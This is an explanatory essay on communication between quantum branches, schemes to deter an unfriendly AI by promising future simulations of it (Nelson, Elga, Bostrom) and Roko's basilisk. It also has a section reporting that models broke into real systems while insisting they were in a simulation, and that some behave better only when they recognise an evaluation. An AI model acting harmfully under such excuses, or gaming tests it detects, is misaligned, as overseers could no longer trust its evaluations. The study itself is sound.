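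Melnychuk, Giaccone and colleagues (2024), in *An Improved Bound on Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, tested the same idea at Fermilab, the US particle physics laboratory. They strengthened the signal by replacing the 3 volts with 7.45 watts of radio power, and made the receiver more sensitive by cooling its circuit to 1.9 degrees above absolute zero. They needed only 66 bits, 25 of them from an ordinary program. They found no excess power and lowered the limit on ε to 1.15 × 10⁻¹², about one-fortieth of the first phone's limit.

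The connection would be delicate, because the sender in one branch and the listener in the other have to act in the same place at the same time. The group therefore adjusted the timing until both versions of each step took equally long, and a computer ran everything from a fixed program. The experimenters never saw the individual quantum bits, or even a plot of the quantum data, in case a surprising result led them to act differently in one branch and the two versions of the experiment fell out of step.

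These limits don't rule out a phone between branches. The received power is at most ε²w²P, where P is the sender's power and w is the weight of the sender's branch. At the Fermilab limit, a billion-watt transmitter in a branch of weight one half could deliver 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts, which a good radio receiver can detect. If the branch's weight is one in a million, the power drops to about 10⁻²⁷ watts.

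Kaplan and Rajendran found a more basic problem, which is that w is a share of the quantum state of the whole universe. Setting it to one half in Ana's case assumes that the universe had a single, nearly classical history until she made her measurement. Polkovnikov and colleagues explicitly make the same assumption. On the standard theory of cosmic inflation, however, quantum fluctuations produced the structure of the universe, and everything we observe has only a tiny weight in the whole state. The extra field is then practically zero whatever ε is, and nothing anyone does locally can strengthen it. The null results therefore mean either that ε is very small or that our whole observed universe has a very small weight, in which case an Everett phone would be useless.

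A positive result would have been very strong evidence for many-worlds, since the effect vanishes if the state collapses on measurement. Standard many-worlds is linear and predicts the null results, so they are not evidence against it. *Ruling out nonlinear modifications of quantum theory with contextuality* (2025) proposes a different test for nonlinearity. Some sets of quantum states give results that no assignment of fixed, pre-existing values can explain, and a nonlinear evolution can turn such a set into one that fixed values do explain. Experimenters would test the states before and after the evolution to see whether this had happened. The method still has to be extended to continuous quantities such as position to cover the more realistic nonlinear theories.

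### Violaris's protocol

Violaris (2026), in *Quantum observers can communicate across multiverse branches*, argues that ordinary quantum mechanics already permits communication between branches. Polchinski discussed such communication in a theory that most physicists expect to be false, and thought it "even more bizarre" than signalling faster than light.

Violaris uses Wigner's friend, a thought experiment named after the physicist Eugene Wigner. The friend makes a measurement inside a sealed laboratory. Wigner stays outside and treats the laboratory and the friend as one large quantum system. Violaris gives him complete control over this system, so he can run everything inside the laboratory forwards or backwards.

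Ana is the friend. Each state below has three parts. The first is a label, 0 or 1, for the qubit, the number of the room Ana is in and her memory of the result, which always agree. The second is the rest of her mind and the laboratory, and the third is a sheet of paper. Each line leaves out a factor of 1/√2.

1. Ana measures the qubit and enters room 0 or room 1, depending on the result: |0⟩|ready⟩|blank⟩ + |1⟩|ready⟩|blank⟩
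2. She looks around the room and thinks of a message: |0⟩|thoughts₀⟩|blank⟩ + |1⟩|thoughts₁⟩|blank⟩
3. She writes it down: |0⟩|thoughts₀⟩|m₀⟩ + |1⟩|thoughts₁⟩|m₁⟩
4. Wigner runs step 2 backwards without touching the paper: |0⟩|ready⟩|m₀⟩ + |1⟩|ready⟩|m₁⟩
5. He switches the labels: |1⟩|ready⟩|m₀⟩ + |0⟩|ready⟩|m₁⟩
6. He runs step 2 forwards again: |1⟩|thoughts₁⟩|m₀⟩ + |0⟩|thoughts₀⟩|m₁⟩

At the end, the Ana in room 1 remembers thinking of m₁, but her paper reads m₀, and the reverse is true in room 0. The message can be as long as the paper allows. Violaris points out that steps 2 to 4 are a standard trick in reversible computing, in which you compute an answer, copy it somewhere safe, then undo the computation.

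Violaris proves that Wigner can't use the simpler method of leaving Ana alone and swapping the messages directly unless he knows what they are. Without that knowledge, he would need one fixed operation that turns whatever Ana-0 wrote into whatever Ana-1 wrote, and the reverse. The operation would have to leave "yes" unchanged if both of them wrote "yes", but turn "yes" into "no" if Ana-0 wrote "yes" and Ana-1 wrote "no", and no single operation does both. Switching the labels avoids this problem because Wigner arranged the measurement and so knows what the labels are.

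That is also why Wigner has to reverse Ana's thinking first. In an earlier version of the protocol, which Violaris describes in an appendix, only one Ana writes a message, and Wigner erases just her memory of its content. But composing a message changes her brain in many other ways. Wigner doesn't know what those changes are, so he can't construct an operation that exchanges the two Anas. Reversing the whole process returns them to a point where, apart from the paper, they differ only in the label. He needs to know the physical laws governing the laboratory in complete detail, but he doesn't need to know what Ana wrote.

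Each time Wigner performs the reversal, for a moment nobody in the laboratory has the experiences that produced the messages. In *What Do Black Holes Teach Us About Wigner's Friend?*, Adlam (2026) discusses a related case in which an outsider reverses an observer's entire measurement. This erases her result, and on the Everett picture both branches cease to exist. Wigner's reversal does not go that far, because the label and the paper still distinguish the branches.

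### Moved messages or altered people

Each branch in the protocol unfolds exactly as it would if the other were absent, although the protocol seems to conflict with this. We can see this by following the second term alone. Ana sees a 1, goes to room 1 and writes m₁. Wigner erases her thoughts, changes the label to 0 and sets her going again. She now has the experiences of someone in room 0, thinks of m₀ and finds m₁ on the paper. The first term plays no part in this. If the qubit had started in state 1, there would only ever have been one branch, and she would have ended up in the same position.

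Violaris herself says that nothing in the protocol, at this level of abstraction, can determine whether Wigner moved a message from one woman to another or turned the woman who wrote it into the woman who reads it. She insists, correctly, only on the causal history: someone with the experience of room 1 produced the message, and someone with the experience of room 0 received it. Whether that counts as communication between branches depends on one's theory of personal identity. A person who thinks Wigner altered Ana can describe the whole episode without any message crossing between branches.

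The same point weakens the experimental test that Violaris proposes. Suppose m₁ contains a new mathematical proof, but the Ana who reads it remembers writing something else. Violaris compares the question of who discovered the proof to the time-travel puzzle in which someone copies a proof from the future and publishes it, so that nobody ever works it out. If only a thinking agent can create knowledge, she argues, then the proof is evidence that the other Ana existed and was just as real. She suggests that this might distinguish many-worlds from Bohmian mechanics, a single-world theory without collapse that normally makes the same predictions.

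However, a believer in a single world can easily explain where the proof came from. Its author did exist in this world, a little earlier. She worked it out in room 1, and Wigner then erased her memory and changed her label. The reader would find the proof whether or not a second branch existed, so the test doesn't seem to distinguish between the theories that Violaris wants to separate.

### Why the protocol cannot reach an AI in another history

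Violaris says that today's quantum computers could probably run a toy version with six qubits, three of which stand in for the friend's mind and the rest of the laboratory. Several groups have proposed going further by encoding an observer in a quantum computer. An AI program would suit this much better than a person, because a quantum computer can in principle run any of its programs backwards. Such an AI might one day leave notes for its counterparts in the branches of its own computation, in whatever sense Ana does.

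It could not reach a branch that split off in the ordinary way. Wigner succeeds because he seals the laboratory before the measurement and lets nothing out. If one photon escapes with a record of which room Ana entered, he has to recover it before he can exchange the branches cleanly. Outside a laboratory, air and light immediately record everything, and some of the light escapes into space. Light that bounced off a building a year ago is now up to a light year away, and nobody can catch up with it to recover the record.

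Wigner also has to remain outside both branches. Once he learns Ana's result, there are two of him, and neither can operate on the other's laboratory. An unfriendly AI that took power in another history is in the same position relative to us. Its history and ours differ in the state of the whole planet and in all the light that has left it since they separated. Everyone who might want to exchange the two histories is already inside one of them. Greater intelligence would help an AI build better sealed laboratories for future measurements, but it would not bring back the light that has already escaped.

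The Everett phone has no trouble with decoherence, so a nonlinear theory is the only one of the two routes that could connect us to such an AI even in principle. Kaplan and Rajendran note that people could divide a computation, or other work, between branches. A million versions of a research team could each try a different approach, and the one that succeeded could broadcast the answer to the rest, though from a branch with only a millionth of the weight. An AI would have good reason to do the same, and could also try to talk to humans in other branches. But this requires an ε above zero and a history in which our branches aren't already a negligible part of the total, and an AI can't change either condition, however intelligent it is.

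The most explicit proposal to use travel between branches against hostile AIs is in *Back to the Future*, by the futurist Alexey Turchin. The paper is mostly about rescuing people from extreme suffering, including people in the past and people whom an AI tortures in another branch. Turchin's main method is for benevolent AIs to create huge numbers of copies of each sufferer at the moment after the pain stops, so that the sufferer should expect to find herself among them. In a short section near the end, he also suggests finding a way to travel between Everett branches and "invade" those where evil AIs have appeared. He warns that the route would work in both directions, so the travellers' home branch would need defences.

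Turchin suggests two ways to travel between branches. The first relies on the idea that different pasts can lead to the same present state. A traveller enters a state that could have arisen in either branch, then makes a measurement to find out which one he is in. This requires no new physics, but nothing moves between branches. If an exact copy of the traveller exists in the AI's branch, he was already there, and the measurement only tells him where he is. He brings no weapons or knowledge that the branch did not already contain. This counts as travel only on the view of personal identity that Turchin adopts for the rest of the paper, on which a copy of a person is that person and causal continuity doesn't matter. Even then, it is not an invasion, because the traveller's preparations change nothing in the AI's branch.

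Turchin's second suggestion is to use the residual coherence between separated branches. He calls this "closer to science fiction now", which is fair, because steering the leftover interference would require controlling the same scattered records that Wigner keeps from forming, and Turchin gives no method for collecting them. Elsewhere in the paper, he assumes that AIs in different branches can't send each other data, and has the benevolent ones cooperate by predicting what the others will do.

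## Deterring an unfriendly AI with future simulations

A promise published today will be on record in every branch that descends from today, though nobody can send a message to a branch that has already split off. In 2007 Rolf Nelson described such a promise on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. People would promise that if they ever controlled a friendly AI, one that shares human values, they would use it to simulate the unfriendly AIs that might have taken over instead. Each simulated AI would choose whether to destroy humanity, believing the choice was real, and the simulators would treat it according to its choice. A real unfriendly AI could not be sure it was outside such a simulation, so it might spare humanity just in case.

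Nelson later discussed the plan on a blog, which includes two lists of ways it could fail, *Things that could go wrong* (2007) and *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012).

### An AI that wants 400 decimal places

In Nelson's example, either people build a friendly AI in 2040 or someone accidentally releases an AI whose only goal is to compute a quantity, C, to 400 decimal places. The second AI has read the whole internet and is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, which would kill everyone as a side effect. Nelson assumes that nobody can make the good outcome more likely, so all anyone can do in advance is make a promise.

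He promises that if the good outcome happens, then in about 2050 he will ask the friendly AI to create a copy of the unfriendly one, with the same goals, beliefs and observations. If the copy tries to destroy mankind, he will shut it down before it computes C. If it rewrites itself to be friendly and computes C harmlessly, he will let it finish.

This goal suits the plan well. A calculation done inside a simulation is still a calculation, so the copy can fully achieve the goal there. Computing 400 digits is also a finite task that doesn't require the whole Earth.

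Let s be the probability the AI gives to being in the simulation. Let P₁ be its chance of finishing C if it is real and takes over the Earth, and P₂ its chance if it spares humanity, which we can take to be the same in the simulation. An attack succeeds only if the AI is real, so attacking is worth (1 − s)P₁ and sparing humanity is worth P₂. Sparing pays if

s > 1 − P₂/P₁

A takeover protects the AI from accidents and from people who might switch it off. If this raises its chance of finishing from 99% to 99.9%, sparing humanity is the better choice once s exceeds 0.9%. If people would probably stop an AI that left them in charge, so that P₂ is only 50%, s must exceed about 50%. The AI may also doubt that the simulators would let a cooperative copy finish. If it gives this only a 10% chance, the threshold in the first case rises from 0.9% to about 8%.

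How large could s be? A common objection is that the friendly AI could not possibly simulate every AI that might have existed, since mathematicians alone could supply an enormous number of constants to compute. But it doesn't have to. Suppose there are K equally likely unfriendly AIs, and f is the chance that humanity succeeds and goes on to simulate M of them, picked at random. Any particular AI then has a chance of (1 − f)/K of being the one that really takes over, and can expect fM/K simulated copies of itself. K cancels, leaving

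s = fM/(fM + 1 − f)

If f is 1%, a single simulation gives s = 1%, just above the lower threshold, and a hundred simulations give about 50%. If f is one in a million, the friendly AI needs about 9,000 simulations to reach 0.9%.

This formula treats each simulated copy as exactly as good a candidate for being "me" as the original. That assumption has its own literature.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

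In December 2007 Nelson noted on his blog that the philosopher Adam Elga had already described a similar plan with a human target. In Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battle station on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The force tells him that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the station, with exactly the same experiences, including reading this message. It will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should think himself as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and should surrender.

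To show why the odds should be even, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al and toss a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. Al and the duplicate wake up in identical circumstances. The toss has nothing to do with the duplication, so Al should give heads a probability of 10%, and should still do so if he learns that he is Al.

Elga then argues, in the disputed step, that Al should also stay 10% confident of heads if he learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. Suppose the researchers let only one of the two wake up, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes knew in advance that someone would wake up feeling just like this, so he has learned nothing about the coin. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would conclude that the coin had landed heads even when it had landed tails.

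"Al and heads" must be a ninth as probable as "Al and tails", and also a ninth as probable as "duplicate and tails". The two tails cases are therefore equally likely, at 45% each, which leaves 5% for each of the heads cases. Al's chance of being Al is 5% + 45%, or one half.

In *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects that principles like Elga's confuse uncertainty with risk and tend to produce incoherent beliefs in some paradoxical cases. Other critics call the argument circular, because the waking man has learned nothing about the coin only if he already considered himself equally likely to be either person. Nelson's proposal could withstand most of these objections because it doesn't require even odds. If an AI thought it was ten times less likely to be any given copy than the original, the friendly AI could run ten times as many copies.

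Elga's case differs from Nelson's in a more serious way. Elga applies his principle only to people in the same possible world. He calls it absurd to extend it to a brain in a vat that exists only in some other possible world, however well its experiences match one's own. In a universe with a single history, Nelson's original AI and its copies never both exist, because the original exists only if humanity failed and the copies exist only if it succeeded. Elga's principle therefore can't settle the odds that the AI is the original rather than a copy. The AI has to judge how likely humanity was to succeed, and it may be clever enough to work out that humanity never had a chance. If many-worlds is true and quantum accidents decided the outcome, the original and the copies do exist in the same universe. But they are in branches of different weight, so the AI still has to decide how to compare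 copies across branches, and counting copies alone raises the same problem as counting branches.

Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with telling Dr. Evil to surrender. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats in his station, each with his experiences and facing torture if it surrendered. The defence force could respond with thousands of brains, and he could respond with millions. Nelson's 2007 list includes a version of this, in which the AI creates many simulated copies of itself. The friendly side might not win such a race, because an unfriendly AI that succeeded would also control vast resources and could later simulate its younger self and reward the copies that attacked.

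### Simulators with other plans

Nelson's first list includes several AIs that would never consider the threat properly. One destroys the world before it thinks about simulations. Another has creators who believe their own world is real and build that belief into it as an axiom. An AI that arose by evolution might have found it useful to act as though it were not simulated. Nelson calls such AIs irrational, in the sense that AIs in their position would do better on average if they took the possibility seriously. But an AI can also disregard the threat without making a mistake, if its goal refers explicitly to the world outside any simulation or if it has a policy of ignoring all attempts to manipulate it.

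Nelson's 2012 version adds that people never change their actions because of a simulation argument, which bases one's chance of being simulated on the number of simulated observers. He suggests that the reasons for this may apply to many or even all other powerful intelligences. He had already guessed that Elga, if asked, would admit that he would not surrender in Dr. Evil's place.

The simulations might also require too many resources or be too easy to detect. In an email to Nelson, the writer gwern suggested scenarios in which nobody could credibly have the resources to simulate an AI. For example, an AI might use more and more computing power to find out whether its universe has a limit. Participants in a 2010 discussion replied that a simulation could be cruder than reality, since an AI that had never been outside would not know how much detail to expect. That helps with small discrepancies,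 but not much if the AI can work out from the physics it observes that nobody would have enough resources to simulate it.

Michael Vassar, commenting on the first list, raised a problem that a better simulation would not solve. The AI might conclude that it is probably in a simulation, but one built for another purpose. Nelson's simulators reward mercy, while others might be studying takeovers or might want to see what the AI does when nobody interferes. The formula for s counts only simulators who reward mercy. If s is 1% but the AI also sees a 1% chance that its simulators reward an attack equally well, the two incentives cancel. Vassar also pointed out that a small chance of an infinite payoff in the real world could make an AI act as if it were in the real world.

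In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "anthropic capture" for an AI being restrained by the thought that it may be in a simulation. His argument relies on simulators in general. A young superintelligence that uses only a small part of one planet's resources would take far less computation to simulate than one that has spread through space. Mature civilisations could therefore simulate huge numbers of young ones, and if even a few chose to, a young AI should take seriously the possibility that it is simulated. It might then behave cautiously even if no simulator exists and nobody has promised anything. Anthropic capture therefore requires less than Nelson's plan, but it is more vulnerable to Vassar's objection because the AI has to guess what unknown simulators want, whereas under Nelson's plan it at least knows what one group has promised to reward.

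Turchin combined the two approaches in *Message to Any Future AI*, which is addressed to the AI. He argues that the AI is probably in a simulation, with an unknown number of levels, meant to test whether it is benevolent to humans. He calls one of his supporting arguments "Rolf Nelson's attack".

### Whether anyone would keep the promise

The promise works only if making it changes what people later do. Nelson's second list includes the possibility that survivors will no longer want to bother, or will meet a vague obligation in the most convenient and least effective way. It also includes the possibility that the promise is unnecessary because a friendly AI would run the simulations anyway. People could have good reasons not to keep the promise, since a simulated AI might escape and future ethical rules might forbid creating minds for this purpose.

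Nelson's own "Open Promise" of November 2007 seems vulnerable to the charge of vagueness because it leaves its terms to be worked out later. After a good outcome, people would ask an AI to work out the best promise they could have made beforehand, and then keep it. Keeping the promise must take no more than about 0.00001 of their resources and must not require anything blatantly unethical, such as hurting simulated beings where that is forbidden. The promise must also do enough good to be worthwhile. Nelson's example is cutting the chance of humanity's destruction from 50% to less than 49.9995%.

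That budget is generous for an AI that only wants 400 digits. It is worth much less to a paperclip maximizer, which may see no value in simulated clips and always wants more real ones. The simulators could offer to make real clips outside the simulation, as David Matolcsi's later version of the plan does, but running more simulations wouldn't raise the AI's expected reward. With M simulations, the AI is about M times as likely to be in one, but gets only 1/M of the budget if it is. If f is 1% and the total budget is 0.00001 of the friendly side's resources, the AI gains by sparing humanity only if that takes less than about one ten-millionth of its own resources, assuming both sides would control equal amounts. Nelson acknowledges that cooperation may be impossible with an AI like this if even a tiny change of plan uses some minimum amount of resources.

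In 2007, he thought the plan would probably fail, but that its chance of success was not negligible and the stakes might make it worth trying.

### Ignoring threats in advance

In 2010 a forum commenter objected that the unfriendly AI could commit first. Before looking at the outside world, it could modify itself so that it did not understand threats of this kind. When the friendly AI simulated it, the simulation would begin with the same modification, so the threat could not deter the unfriendly AI.

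But this modification protects the AI only if the simulators give up. If they switch off every copy that attacks, including the modified ones, the modified AI gets the same (1 − s)P₁ as any other attacker. When s is above the threshold, it does worse than an AI that responds to the threat by sparing humanity. Below the threshold, the threat would have failed anyway. A reply in the 2010 discussion used this comparison to conclude that people should avoid building an AI that doesn't believe the simulation argument.

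The comparison assumes that the simulators would punish an AI that would have ignored the threat anyway. By then humanity has already survived, and switching off modified copies would only uphold a policy meant to influence AIs in other possible histories. A friendly AI that reasons causally would have no reason to do this. One that follows logical decision theory might keep the policy anyway, but the unfriendly AI could keep its own policy of ignoring threats for the same reason, and the theory doesn't determine which of them should give way.

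Another reply was that the objection holds only if every AI modifies itself to ignore threats and every deterrence simulation counts as a threat. The second condition isn't obviously true. A simulated AI owes its existence to the simulators and gets to finish its calculation if it cooperates, so it could see the arrangement as an offer.

### From deterrence to trade

Others in the mailing-list thread had already reworked the plan as cooperation. In their version, neither side has the advantage of moving first. Friendly and unfriendly AIs simulate each other, and each gives up something where it is in control because it expects the other to do the same.

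In 2010 a forum writer compared this to counterfactual mugging, with the unfriendly AI as the player who sees the coin land tails and has to decide whether to pay. Humanity might have succeeded but didn't, and the AI now gives up a small part of its world because a friendly AI would have given it something in the other outcome. If the concession costs c and the friendly AI would have given b, the policy was worth having in advance if

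fb > (1 − f)c

If f is 1%, the AI has to value what it would have received more than 99 times as much as what it gives up. The paperclip maximizer faced the same condition earlier, when it was uncertain whether it was in a simulation.

The AI's reasons for complying are different, though. Under Nelson's plan, an AI that cares only about what its own action causes can still spare humanity, because it might be inside the simulation and about to lose its reward. The trade can work even if the AI knows it is real, but the AI must, like the player in the puzzle, either be updateless or care about other branches. Caring about other branches gives it a reason to comply only if many-worlds is true and quantum accidents decided the outcome.

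The surprising conclusion drawn from this comparison is that, other things being equal, an unfriendly AI is better than no AI at all. An unfriendly AI can trade with the friendly AIs that might have existed, whereas a world in which civilisation has ended and left no AI behind has nothing to offer them. On this view, people who could replace a catastrophe that leaves no AI with an unfriendly AI should do so, as long as they give up only a negligible chance of a friendly one.

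This follows if the trade works and the AI doesn't do enough harm elsewhere to outweigh it, for example to aliens who would otherwise have built something better. But it would be very dangerous to act on. One commenter suggested building an unfriendly AI, keeping it encrypted, and releasing it if some other disaster became certain, but admitted that this could easily go wrong. Suppose the chance of such a disaster is 10% and the AI would devote 0.00001 of its resources to friendly values. By that measure, the plan's expected gain is one millionth of a good future. The plan does more harm than good if storing the AI adds more than a one-in-a-million chance that it escapes and destroys a good future. The writer later became much less certain of the ranking and saw no way to use it.

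### What current models do when they suspect a simulation

Nelson assumed that an AI would behave better if it suspected that its surroundings were not real. Current models often suspect this. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, and in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

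Suspecting that it is in a simulation can have the opposite effect on an AI to the one Nelson wanted. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. It kept stating that it was in a simulation and explained away evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, they judged 79% of it to be a sign of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions.

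Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with the evidence changed. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention the possibility, but not significantly less likely to go ahead. When told plainly that it was connected to the public internet, it did not publish the software by the original route. Nelson's proposal requires an AI that would attack if it were sure the world was real, but holds back because it has doubts. Mythos 5 instead carried on while professing doubts and held back after being told the connection was real.

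It is unclear whether the model believed what it wrote. Anthropic at first took its statements at face value, but later said it should have been more careful about inferring a belief from them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examined a separate incident during UK AISI's own testing and found the same kind of invalid reasoning. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Tests of models from other companies gave similar results. If "this is only a simulation" is partly an excuse, these cases are weaker evidence of how an AI would act if it sincerely doubted that its situation was real.

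In other tests, models do behave more carefully when they think they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the previous version, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

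The results are easier to reconcile if a model's behavior depends on what it thinks the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its performance on safety tests. Telling it the test's correct purpose changed its performance substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose changed it substantially in the opposite direction. A model that thinks someone is measuring its conduct has a reason to behave well, while one that thinks it is in a hacking exercise may conclude that it is supposed to attack.

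This is close to Vassar's objection. An AI that suspects it is in a simulation still has to work out who built the simulation and what they would reward, and Nelson's plan fails if the AI gets this wrong. His promise was meant to give the AI the right answer, but none of these tests offered a model a similar promise, or gave it a goal of its own that it would lose by attacking. The tests count against the idea that doubt about reality is enough to restrain an AI, which is a bigger problem for anthropic capture than for an explicit promise.

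Even if an AI behaved well when it suspected it was in a simulation, this would help only if it could not tell a simulation from a real chance to take over. Participants in the forum discussion of Nelson's plan mentioned the car makers whose engine software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. In a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and UK AISI over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the test. If they recognise the test, their restraint could disappear in a real takeover, where Nelson's plan depends on it.

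## Quantum lotteries and Roko's 2010 post

Nelson hoped that an AI would behave better because of what people might later do to it. On 23 July 2010, Roko Mijic described the reverse, a future AI whose possible threats force people to change their behaviour now, in "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". He posted it on LessWrong, a discussion forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the year before. The threat became famous as "Roko's basilisk", after the mythical creature that kills with a glance. The post's title refers to Roko's proposed escape, which was to gamble on quantum events and become enormously rich in a few branches.

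Yudkowsky soon deleted the post, so later accounts depend on copies and quotations. The article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, which is mostly hostile to LessWrong, describes both the threat and the gamble.

### Donors who give too little

In *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, which he had posted the day before, Roko argued that markets pay people to be useful to strangers, while nothing comparable rewards efficient charity. He added that people who give away most of their income seem odd to their friends and may put off potential partners who are thinking of their own future children. According to RationalWiki's article, some donors to the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, had partners who threatened to leave them over the money.

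The second post added a much worse downside. Yudkowsky had suggested building a friendly AI to pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. Such an AI would want to exist as soon as possible, because about 150,000 people die every day and it could save many of them. People who understand this could bring the date forward by donating, and they would donate more if they expected the AI to punish them for holding back. Although the AI can't threaten anyone before it exists, Roko thought that donors might predict its policy, and that an AI using a logical decision theory might carry out the punishment because donors could predict it. If a donor had died by then, the AI could punish a simulation of them.

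This puts the danger on people who already give money to prevent human extinction but give less than all of their disposable income, while those who have never thought about extinction are safe. Roko suggested that the victims might be "the least generous half" of current donors, and that anyone who had considered the possibility of punishment and still held back would be a more likely target. He presented this as an "ominous possibility" rather than a forecast. A few months later, he put the probability of such harm at roughly 1 in 500.

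### A fortune in a few branches

Suppose Ana has $10,000 that she could donate, but instead she stakes it on a quantum measurement that pays $1 billion if she wins. At fair odds, she wins in branches that make up 1/100,000 of the total weight and loses her money in the rest. Her expected winnings are $1 billion × 1/100,000 = $10,000, the same amount she started with.

The bet does ease the altruist's burden. In the winning branches, Ana can give away 99% of her fortune and still have $10 million. Whether the bet does more good than an ordinary donation depends on how the good a donation does grows with its size. If $1 billion does 300,000 times as much good as $10,000, the bet triples the expected good. If it does only 30,000 times as much, because the best opportunities run out, the bet cuts the expected good by 70%.

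Large sums might do disproportionately more good if a project achieves nothing until it has, say, $500 million. If nobody else will contribute, $10,000 is useless and Ana might as well gamble. But other people usually do contribute. Suppose the project is short by an unknown amount, equally likely to be anything up to $1 billion. Ana's $10,000 then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of closing the gap, which is also her chance of winning the bet, so she gains nothing by gambling.

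If many donors adopted the plan, it would do visible damage in almost all branches. With 1,000 donors making separate bets, about 99% of the branches by weight would contain no winner, and charities in those branches would be $10 million poorer.

Real bets also cost money. One forum participant considered a bitcoin gambling service that kept about 1.8% of each stake, which would reduce Ana's expected winnings to $9,820. The service chose winners by a deterministic calculation, so near-identical versions of a gambler who bet at the same moment might all lose. He proposed letting a quantum random number generator choose when to bet. Someone buying an ordinary lottery ticket could similarly let a quantum device pick the numbers, so that some branch would hold the winning ticket whatever the draw. This guarantees that somebody wins but doesn't change the expected winnings, so a donor who cares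 only about expected good has no reason to prefer a quantum lottery to an ordinary one.

According to RationalWiki's article, Roko thought a person could satisfy the AI by buying a lottery ticket and firmly committing to donate all the winnings. When a commenter asked whether he was actually doing all this, he answered "sure". But it is hard to see why the AI he feared would accept a ticket. An AI that punishes people to get built sooner cares how much they improve its chances, and a $10 ticket is worth at most $10 to it in expectation. If Ana could have given $10,000, she is still at least $9,990 short. Spending the full $10,000 on tickets might satisfy the AI, but then she loses all of it in nearly every branch, just as if she had donated it.

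The article also lists acausal trade with unfriendly AIs in other branches as part of Roko's scheme, but it does not specify what humans would offer or what the AIs would do in return. The connection with the lottery is still fairly clear. If Ana's billion paid for a friendly AI in her branch, that AI would have resources to trade with. But the lottery increases the total on offer only if one billion-dollar donation is more likely to produce a friendly AI than the same expected money spread over all the branches. The lottery already had to meet this condition, and adding a trade does not make it easier to meet.

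### The ban and its aftermath

Yudkowsky replied in the comments, calling Roko an idiot, and within four hours deleted the post and the whole discussion. The reasons he gave in his reply were that the idea could give people nightmares, as Roko said had already happened to someone at the Singularity Institute, and that thinking about such AIs in enough detail might give the AIs a motive to carry out the blackmail. He then banned the subject from LessWrong.

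Many outsiders took this to mean that LessWrong's users believed the argument. Rob Bensinger disputes this in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), writing that other commenters promptly rejected the argument. Their main objection was that an AI, once it exists, gains nothing by punishing people for what they did earlier. According to RationalWiki's article, some commenters complained that merely reading the post had put them in danger, but the deleted comments also contained extensive refutations.

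In a later explanation that Bensinger also quotes, Yudkowsky said he was shocked that somebody would think he had found an idea that would make future AIs torture anyone who had it, and then immediately publish it. Yudkowsky considered Roko's version obviously wrong, but thought that some variant might be dangerous. He admitted he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko, and elsewhere called removing the post "a huge mistake".

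Bensinger shows that Roko was criticizing the Singularity Institute's plan for AI, although popular accounts often present the basilisk as an attempt to frighten people into funding AI research. When a commenter named Gerard said that threats of torture would bring the institute a mob with pitchforks instead of more money, Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted the institute to replace coherent extrapolated volition with a goal that could not lead an AI to punish the people trying to prevent extinction. Bensinger attributes the confusion to a mistake in logic. Roko argued that if people build this kind of AI, it will punish those who don't donate. Someone who accepts that can conclude either that people should donate or that nobody should build the AI, and Roko concluded the second. RationalWiki's article compares the basilisk to Pascal's wager,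 the argument that one should believe in God because the possible punishment is so great, but also acknowledges that Roko was partly trying to expose a flaw in Yudkowsky's plan.

The ban lasted more than five years and probably made matters worse for anyone who was frightened. Moderators removed counterarguments along with everything else, and distressed LessWrong readers who could not discuss the subject there started emailing RationalWiki's editors. People were also unsure what the ban covered. One thread discussed "rescue simulations", an idea from the comments on Roko's post. A friendly AI might simulate past lives in large numbers but avert the tragedies in them, so a person about to suffer something terrible might hope to be in a simulation and be spared. One participant raised the idea to show how absurd such hopes and fears were. Another warned that the thread was getting close to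 banned topics, but continued because nobody had said exactly what was banned.

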